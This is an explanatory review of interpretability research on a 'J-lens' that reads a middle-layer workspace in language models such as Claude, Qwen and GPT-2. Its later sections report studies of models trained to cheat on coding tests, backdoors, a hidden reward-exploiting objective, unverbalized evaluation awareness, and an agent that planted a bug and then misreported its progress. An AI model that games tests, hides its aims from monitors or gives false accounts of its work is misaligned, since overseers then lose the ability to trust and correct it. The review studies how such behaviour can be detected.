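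Ostrow and colleagues come closest to a demonstration. They generated tokens with a hidden Markov model, a simple system that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. They then applied the J-lens to a Bayes filter, which predicts the next token optimally by keeping a probability for each hidden state, and to a small transformer that had learned to do the same. In both systems, when they changed the task to make a feature's effects more or less coherent, the lens's response to that feature changed as their theory predicted. A Bayes filter has no specialised modules to broadcast to, so the lens can give an orderly response even in a system that we would not expect to have a workspace.

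The argument explains why a middle layer of Claude contains words that the model has not yet said, why swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changes the sport that Claude names, and why "fight" appears at the start of a line that will end in "fight". It also partly explains "spider" in the question about legs, because a text that refers to an animal that spins webs will often name it eventually.

This explanation accounts less well for what happens after a swap. Alignment with future output implies that adding "ant" makes the word "ant" more likely, but not that Claude will answer "six". Even less does it imply that putting 63 into two different steps of a calculation will produce 70 in one case and 133 in the other. Those results require later components to take the concept as an input and apply the right operation to it. A sceptic can reply that later layers naturally use what earlier layers store,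 but would then be accepting much of the functional claim.

Selectivity is weaker evidence against the sceptic than it first appears. Swapping Spanish for French changed Claude's answers about the language but left its Spanish prose intact, even though that prose is also future output. But the J-lens vector for "French" represents a tendency to say the word "French", and a model can write French without saying that word. The sceptic would therefore expect the swap to affect saying the word and writing the language somewhat differently.

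The deflationary argument therefore explains why the J-lens finds something, but not why the rest of the model uses it in so many ways. If alignment is the whole explanation, readable concepts should appear in every competent autoregressive model, whether or not editing them redirects the model's reasoning. The Mamba models partly fit this pattern, since Wang and Reid could often read the hidden concept in them but had more trouble using it to redirect the answer.

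### Before assistant training, and during pretraining

A more specific suggestion is that the J-space comes from training a model to be an assistant. An assistant has to answer questions, sometimes about itself, so it would benefit from keeping its intermediate results in a form it can report.

Gurnee and colleagues rule out assistant training as the sole origin of the workspace by applying the J-lens to the base model behind one of their production models. When the two models respond to a user who has mentioned a bereavement, words such as "grief" and "sorry" top both readouts. When both are told to copy a sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge, the base model's readout contains "Golden". Across 40 such concepts, the forbidden concept reached the top five of the readout at some point in nearly every trial, in both models.

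They describe the J-space of the base model as "present and load-bearing". These experiments support "present" better than "load-bearing", because they only read the J-space. We need swaps or ablations to show that a base model depends on it. Base models also learn from text that contains many questions and answers, so their pretraining includes examples of reporting and explaining.

The paper leaves open when the J-space appears in pretraining and whether it appears gradually or abruptly. The closest thing to an answer is *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a public collection of lens data for an open 7-billion-parameter model. It covers 24 saved versions of the model (checkpoints), from pretraining through two later stages that extend pretraining. For each checkpoint, the collection records how the averaged Jacobian at layer 20 transforms the same 32 random directions.

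These data need a correction that matters for any comparison with an untrained model. Because the residual stream carries every vector forward unless later layers change it, the Jacobian $J$ contains a copy of the identity matrix $I$. For a direction $v$,

$$J^{\top}v = v + (J - I)^{\top}v$$

Only the second term reflects what the layers do. Suppose two unrelated models each add to $v$ a vector of the same length as $v$, at right angles to $v$ and to the other model's vector. The results will still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, only because both contain $v$. In Olmo, the similarity between the untrained and the fully trained model was 0.509, but it was 0.008 after $v$ was subtracted from both.

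Almost everything in the final lens beyond this pass-through therefore comes from training, and after the correction, the measured path from the first checkpoint to the last is monotone. However, the random directions don't stand for concepts, and the collection contains no swaps across checkpoints, so the geometry could settle long before or long after the model begins to reason with the concepts.

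Researchers could run the missing experiment by fitting a new lens at each checkpoint of an open model and repeating the two-hop swaps, along with a task that should not depend on the J-space. They would have to distinguish when the J-space appears from when the model learns to answer the questions, since no swap can produce the right new answer in a model that doesn't know it. If hidden concepts became readable well before swaps worked, that would mean alignment with future output develops first and flexible use later.

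### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

The broadest independent check on an open-weight model is the one by Nanda's team. The model has 64 layers. When fitting its lens, the team left out the first four positions of each passage, where activations are unusually large. The results that we have met separately look like this together:

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the answer before the model names it | Weak positive effect |
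| Instructions to think of something while copying | Moderate success |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present but less distinct |
| Multilingual prompts | Reproduced, for both readouts and swaps |
| Typos | Reproduced |
| Associations | Low scores, which the team still counts as a success |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the final answer worked at least as well as swapping the hidden step |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

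The workspace band depends on how the layers group into blocks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had three blocks, with the band in the middle. In Qwen, Nanda sees four or five, and the workspace layers seem to consist of two or three overlapping blocks. A workspace might still span several blocks, but having a single middle block may be specific to Claude.

The team tested the J-lens vector for the hidden concept and, for comparison, the logit-lens vector, the Chinese word for the concept and the vector for the final answer. Without the final-answer baseline, the two-hop result would have looked like a weak success.

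Their score for readouts is the harmonic mean of the ranks at which the lens places the hidden concept. This gives the most weight to the lens's best results. If the concept ranks first on one prompt and thousandth on another, the harmonic mean is about 2, while the ordinary mean is 500.5. The score is sensible for testing whether a lens ever finds the concept, but a good score does not mean that it usually does.

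Nanda says his team replicated the core claims, by which he mainly means that the model has a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives some access to it. That fairly describes the multilingual results, but it is narrower than the full workspace claim because the reported tests did not cover selectivity or the connections between the J-space and the model's weights. The failure on arithmetic matters because arithmetic gave some of the best evidence on Claude, but it could be due to an error by the team or to a weaker model.

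### Is it size, or modern pretraining?

If a workspace exists to support several steps of reasoning in one forward pass, small models may not need one. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large models and don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a reduced one or none.

An independent researcher tested this on five models with at most 1.7 billion parameters: two versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and three Qwen3 models from 2025. The researcher fixed the tests and thresholds before collecting most of the data. The main criterion was whether swapping the hidden step in a two-hop question made the implied answer the model's first choice, using only questions that the model had answered correctly:

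| Model | Parameters | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3, base model | 1.7 billion | 18 of 37 |

The difference between the families is too large to be chance. If GPT-2's true success rate were 44%, the Qwen models' combined rate, the probability of it failing 22 times in a row would be about three in a million. The Qwen base model did at least as well as its post-trained counterpart, which is causal evidence that readouts from Claude's base model could not provide. The hidden step was also readable in GPT-2 in most cases, so a readout alone would have missed the difference between the families.

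The researcher concludes that modern pretraining, not size, determines whether a model has a workspace. The data support this only weakly. Within each family, the larger model had about the same success rate as the smaller one, which does count against size. But the smallest Qwen model is larger than the largest GPT-2 tested, so the two families differ in both size and pretraining. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would be a much better match for the Qwen models. Even then, as the researcher acknowledges, "modern pretraining" would include differences in data, architecture and tokeniser.

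Some of this study's 32 successful swaps could have worked because the hidden-step vectors already contain part of the answer. Nanda's team found that, on a much larger Qwen model, swapping the final answer worked at least as well as swapping the hidden step. This study did not make that comparison.

GPT-2 would be a valuable negative control if we could trust the J-lens on it, because a method that found a workspace in every model would not tell us much. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post, suggests that the lens works badly there. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at every layer of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one.

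Claude's J-lens also predicts the next token worse than the logit lens does, so this result alone isn't a failed replication. The more relevant test used tokens one to five places ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage because it averages over later positions. It did worse than the logit lens there too. The post argues that the problem grows with scale, on the grounds that the larger model's gap widens from 5.0 to 7.3 nats (a unit of log probability) as the target moves further ahead. In the smaller model, however, the gap was between 8 and 9 nats at every distance, so the larger model's lens was better throughout by this measure.

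The recipe also mattered far more than it did for Claude. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the average median rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408. A swap that uses such poor directions could fail even if GPT-2 used the hidden concept. Repeating the swaps with a probe built without the J-lens, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude, would distinguish a missing workspace from a bad lens.

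Small size alone may not stop the lens from working. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, reports a partial reproduction of Anthropic's readout results on an open model with 0.8 billion parameters. It doesn't attempt the swaps, and it leaves open whether a model this small has anything like the rich content reported in Claude.

A successful two-hop swap in a small model shows that the model reasons with a concept that the J-lens can find. It doesn't show that the concept serves many functions or that routine tasks don't depend on it. The informal replication on small Qwen and Gemma models found no selectivity, so small modern models may have usable intermediate concepts without the division of labour reported in Claude. Alternatively, the division may exist but cruder edits destroy it.

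### A synergistic core

All this evidence depends on the J-lens or on comparisons with it. Six months before the J-space paper, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) also singled out the middle layers in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, but they did so by measuring synergy, which is information that several sources provide only in combination.

If you flip two fair coins, you can't learn anything about whether they match by looking at only one, but you can tell by looking at both. The one bit of information about whether they match is therefore entirely synergistic. If two people report the same coin flip, you can learn the result from either report, so the information is redundant.

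The researchers applied this idea to attention heads. They gave each model prompts from six categories, from grammar correction to emotional understanding, and recorded the length of every head's output vector at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they calculated how much information the two series of lengths carried about their own next values, and how much of that information persisted in synergistic or redundant form. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

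In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers and the most redundant were near the input and output. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers measured experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative sub-networks, and the model uses only some of them for each token. Earlier work found a similar arrangement in the human brain, where synergy is concentrated in regions that some neuroscientists associate with a global workspace.

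This study includes a comparison across training, which is still missing for the J-space. In Pythia-1B, a small open model with public checkpoints, the pattern across layers looked random at the earliest steps. The peak in the middle layers emerged gradually and then stabilised. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites the peak's absence from randomly initialised networks as evidence that training, not the architecture, produces the core. That seems right, but the measure ranks the heads within a model and rescales the result, so it shows where synergy is concentrated and not whether the total amount has increased.

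The definition of redundancy that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use can also count independent information as synergy. For each outcome, they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, then count the average of these minimums as redundant. Suppose two heads each repeat their own last value, and the two values are independent coin flips. Together, the last values provide two bits about the next pair, and each provides one bit. The formula counts one bit as redundant and leaves one bit as synergistic, although the heads neither share nor combine any information. The full method splits the information further at both time steps, but it builds on this definition, so some of the apparent synergy in the middle layers could come from heads that act independently. A simple check would be to pair heads from unrelated runs, where real integration is impossible,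 and measure how much synergy remains.

The causal experiments make it unlikely that the core is only a statistical artefact. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also harmed performance on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. In one small mathematical model, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of heads than when it updated the redundant half or a random half. Ordinary supervised training showed no such difference.

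But these comparisons don't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth, because the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, where damage may be worse for other reasons. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem with their broadcast heads by also removing random heads from the same layers as a control, and the same control would work here.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* treats the J-space and the synergistic core as independent lines of evidence that converge on the middle layers. The methods are very different, which makes a shared error unlikely. But the agreement is coarse, since researchers have also found that middle layers contain the most multilingual features and the richest representations in general. The synergy measure also uses only the length of a head's output and discards its direction, which encodes the concept, so it can show that heads work together but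 not that they share a format.

Researchers could compare the two more closely in a single open model. If they are aspects of one structure, the heads that best copy J-lens vectors should also be among the most synergistic in their layers. In Pythia-1B, swapping hidden concepts should also start to work around the point in training when the peak in the middle layers appears, provided the model can answer the questions at all.

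## What later training changes in the workspace

Claude's base model already has a J-space, but assistant training changes what appears in it. To find out how, Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its post-trained version the same text and compared the readouts.

### Reactions before the reply

In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol, a common painkiller, and says that the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose. The researchers read the J-lens at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user has asked for anything:

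| Dose | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "safely", "safe", "maximum" |
| 8,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

According to Anthropic, the warning words appear in the base model only when it begins to write its reply. So the base model can represent the danger, but while it reads the message, its J-space mostly represents the user's situation.

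Nine prompts about bereavement gave a similar result. In each, the user mentions a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The researchers tracked the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". Such words top both models' readouts during the replies, but while the models were reading the user's message, the words ranked higher in the post-trained model, often at or near the top. The pattern also appeared when users described other hazards they hadn't noticed.

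Gurnee and colleagues say, loosely, that the assistant's perspective takes over more of the workspace. They also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a base model has to predict the user's next word whereas an assistant doesn't, so post-training can use the activations at the user's words for something else, such as preparing the reply. Words that belong in the reply would then appear earlier, whether or not the model had acquired a point of view in any richer sense. These comparisons only read the J-space. Replacing "dangerous" with "safe" in the J-space, only at the user's words, and then checking whether the reply still contains a warning would show whether the early reactions affect the reply.

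*Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes using such readouts to compare how well different models recognise danger. Its protocol takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and no generated reply. But it takes the reading after the whole prompt, where recognising a danger and preparing to warn about it are hard to tell apart.

### Could the lens cause the difference?

A lens that suits a base model may not suit the same model after further training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied a lens fitted to the base version of Olmo 3 7B to three later checkpoints as they worked through addition problems. At 30 points just before a carried digit, the median rank of that digit in the readout was 49,591 with the final checkpoint's own normalisation and unembedding, but 2 when the base model's were applied to the same activations.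 Just before the result of each small sum, the choice made almost no difference.

A mismatch can therefore hide a concept at one position and leave it readable a few tokens later. For Claude, this gives more reason to doubt that concepts which seem missing from the base model are really absent than to doubt those that appear in the post-trained one, because a poor lens could hide words that change sensibly with the dose but is unlikely to produce them. The base model's readouts did fit their context, which is evidence against a general failure of the lens. A useful check would be to fit a probe for dangerous doses to the base model's activations at the user's words.

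### Signs of self-monitoring

Some of the post-trained model's reactions concern its own behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that opens its turn. They did not when it answered as Claude, and neither word ever ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts.

In another test, the researchers asked for the model's preference on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. They then began its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the readout immediately afterwards, far more than in the base model. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. When they began its answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it defended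 the claim only 3% of the time.

The thought-suppression experiment is harder to interpret. We have seen that both models almost always failed to keep the forbidden concept out of the J-space. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had registered the failure:

| Word in the top five at some point | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
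| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, an assessment of the model's own thinking. They caution that they haven't shown the failure causes these words. The instruction alone might produce them, since people often fail when told not to think of something. Comparing failed attempts with successful ones would help, but there were hardly any successes. The researchers could ablate the forbidden concept and leave the instruction in place. If "damn" still appeared, it would not be a response to the intruding thought.

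### A model trained to cheat on coding tests

If post-training can put the assistant's reactions into the J-space, the J-lens might also reveal harmful dispositions acquired in training. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on four checkpoints of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit coding tests. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which did not mention tests at all. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten at that token, across the workspace layers:

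| Checkpoint | Deception-related words |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with ordinary supervised training | Essentially none |
| After fine-tuning on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | Stronger |
| After safety training, which left some misbehaviour in coding tasks | Weaker, but still present |

One prompt was a request for a function to check credit-card numbers, and nothing in it suggested deception. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three readouts contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

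The second checkpoint is the most revealing because the words appeared before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. They may therefore show that the documents had linked the assistant's coding with deception, but not how often the model would cheat or whether it intended to cheat on this prompt. A good control would be a model trained on the same number of documents describing the same tricks by other people.

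Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they were effects of the fine-tuning and not of the backdoor.

Readouts taken while a model writes code may also reflect what the code looks like, not a disposition that training added. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compared cheating and honest solutions in models trained by reinforcement learning and in their base model. Over the code, the difference between the two kinds of solution in the J-lens readout was almost the same in the trained models as in the base model, with an average cosine of 0.95. Where the models reported on their own conduct, the cosine was only 0.61, but that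 figure comes from a single position instead of an average over hundreds of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this confound when they take readouts at the start of the reply, before the model has written any code.

They also examined a model with a different hidden objective, to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in those of a baseline model without that objective. Nanda was very impressed, because other researchers had taken a long time to find the objective. He doubts that the result will carry over fully to ordinary models, since narrow fine-tuning can make a model represent its training topic even in unrelated contexts.

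Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this doubt in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find with the J-lens and other techniques after some training methods than after others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into a model's normal post-training, and harder still when a model had learned them from another model's outputs. The clear signal in the cheating model may therefore depend a lot on the synthetic documents.

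### Why a silent J-space doesn't prove absence

On prompts unrelated to coding, the J-lens showed no sign of deception in the cheating model at any checkpoint. An auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed the disposition, although the model still misbehaved on coding tasks.

Even with the right prompts, the lens may miss misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without using the J-space, just as it seems to continue a Spanish passage without it. The lens could also miss a plan whose main concept has no single-token name.

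*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) tests whether interpretability methods can detect something a model has recognised but does not mention. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to write a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, and to leave evaluations out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict from earlier activations whether each answer would contain the sign, using 22 J-lens measures, ten linear probes and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods worked reliably.

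The setup may have put the J-lens at a disadvantage. Donnelly and colleagues fitted it to the base model and averaged its scores over layers 24 to 58, which could dilute a signal present in only a few layers. The model may also have learned to connect the format of a test question directly with the section sign, without using a concept of evaluation. But an auditor could face the same difficulties with a real model, and would have no section sign to show that the J-lens had missed something.

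### Training only the reflection

The last experiment changes the J-space on purpose. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training, in four steps:

1. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten thousand tasks and cut off each transcript at a random turn. In some transcripts the model had already done something wrong, such as disabling a function to silence a failing test.
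2. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Haiku 4.5 wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs. For this step only, its prompt included twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on the result, computing the loss on the reflection alone.

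The training data contained no examples of a better way to complete the task. But the reflection depends on the transcript through attention, so the gradients could also change what the model stores while reading the transcript.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In the first test, it summarised its progress in 27 long transcripts where an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. A grader scored the summaries from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The second test used 100 role-plays whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to charge higher fees. The deception score, on a similar scale, fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

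Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space before the model wrote anything. To see whether they mattered, the researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second:

| Test | Model | Intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Before reflection training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabrication | After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
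| Deception | Before reflection training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deception | After reflection training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the fabrication test, the ablation reversed nearly all of the trained model's improvement and had no effect on the original model. The deception result is weaker because the ablation affected both models. It raised the trained model's score by 0.18, undoing about half of its improvement, but also raised the original model's score by 0.10. The gap between the models shrank from 0.33 to 0.25. By that comparison, about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on the ablated words.

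### Other explanations for the improvement

The result fits the workspace account, but training on thousands of thoughtful paragraphs about honesty might make a model more honest in general, whatever it stores at particular points in a transcript. The words that became more active included "constitution" and "reflection", so the J-space may partly have picked up the vocabulary of the training text, as it seems to have done with the documents about cheating. Nanda likes the technique but considers it weak evidence for the paper's main claims, because various theories of how language models work could have motivated it. One could test whether the reflections simply make the model more honest in general by pairing each with the wrong transcript. If honesty improved just as much, the link between the situation and the reflection would not matter.

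To choose which words to ablate, the researchers started with those that had increased most and kept only the ones on a hand-picked list of terms related to ethics and reflection. A fair control would ablate the same number of other words that had increased by similar amounts. In the fabrication test, most of the improvement came from outright admissions, so removing the directions for "honestly" and "truth" might simply make an admission harder to write without changing how the model reasons.

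An informal experiment on Qwen3-8B reproduced the change in behaviour, but with a side effect. The experimenters first fine-tuned the model on arithmetic conversations where it praised a user's correct answer, after which it agreed with wrong answers 52% of the time. Training on reflections alone reduced this to 2%. But the model then disputed correct answers 54% of the time, up from 13% before any fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to disagree more often without getting better at judging answers. The experimenters used one model and one training run, and did not examine the J-space.

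Claude's two tests could miss a similar side effect, because every transcript in the first contains a fabricated bug and every role-play in the second has a hidden deceptive aim. A model would score perfectly on the first if it always confessed to fabrication, and on the second if it always said its instructions had a hidden aim. Adding transcripts with real bugs and role-plays with honest instructions would show whether reflection training makes Claude more honest or only more inclined to confess.
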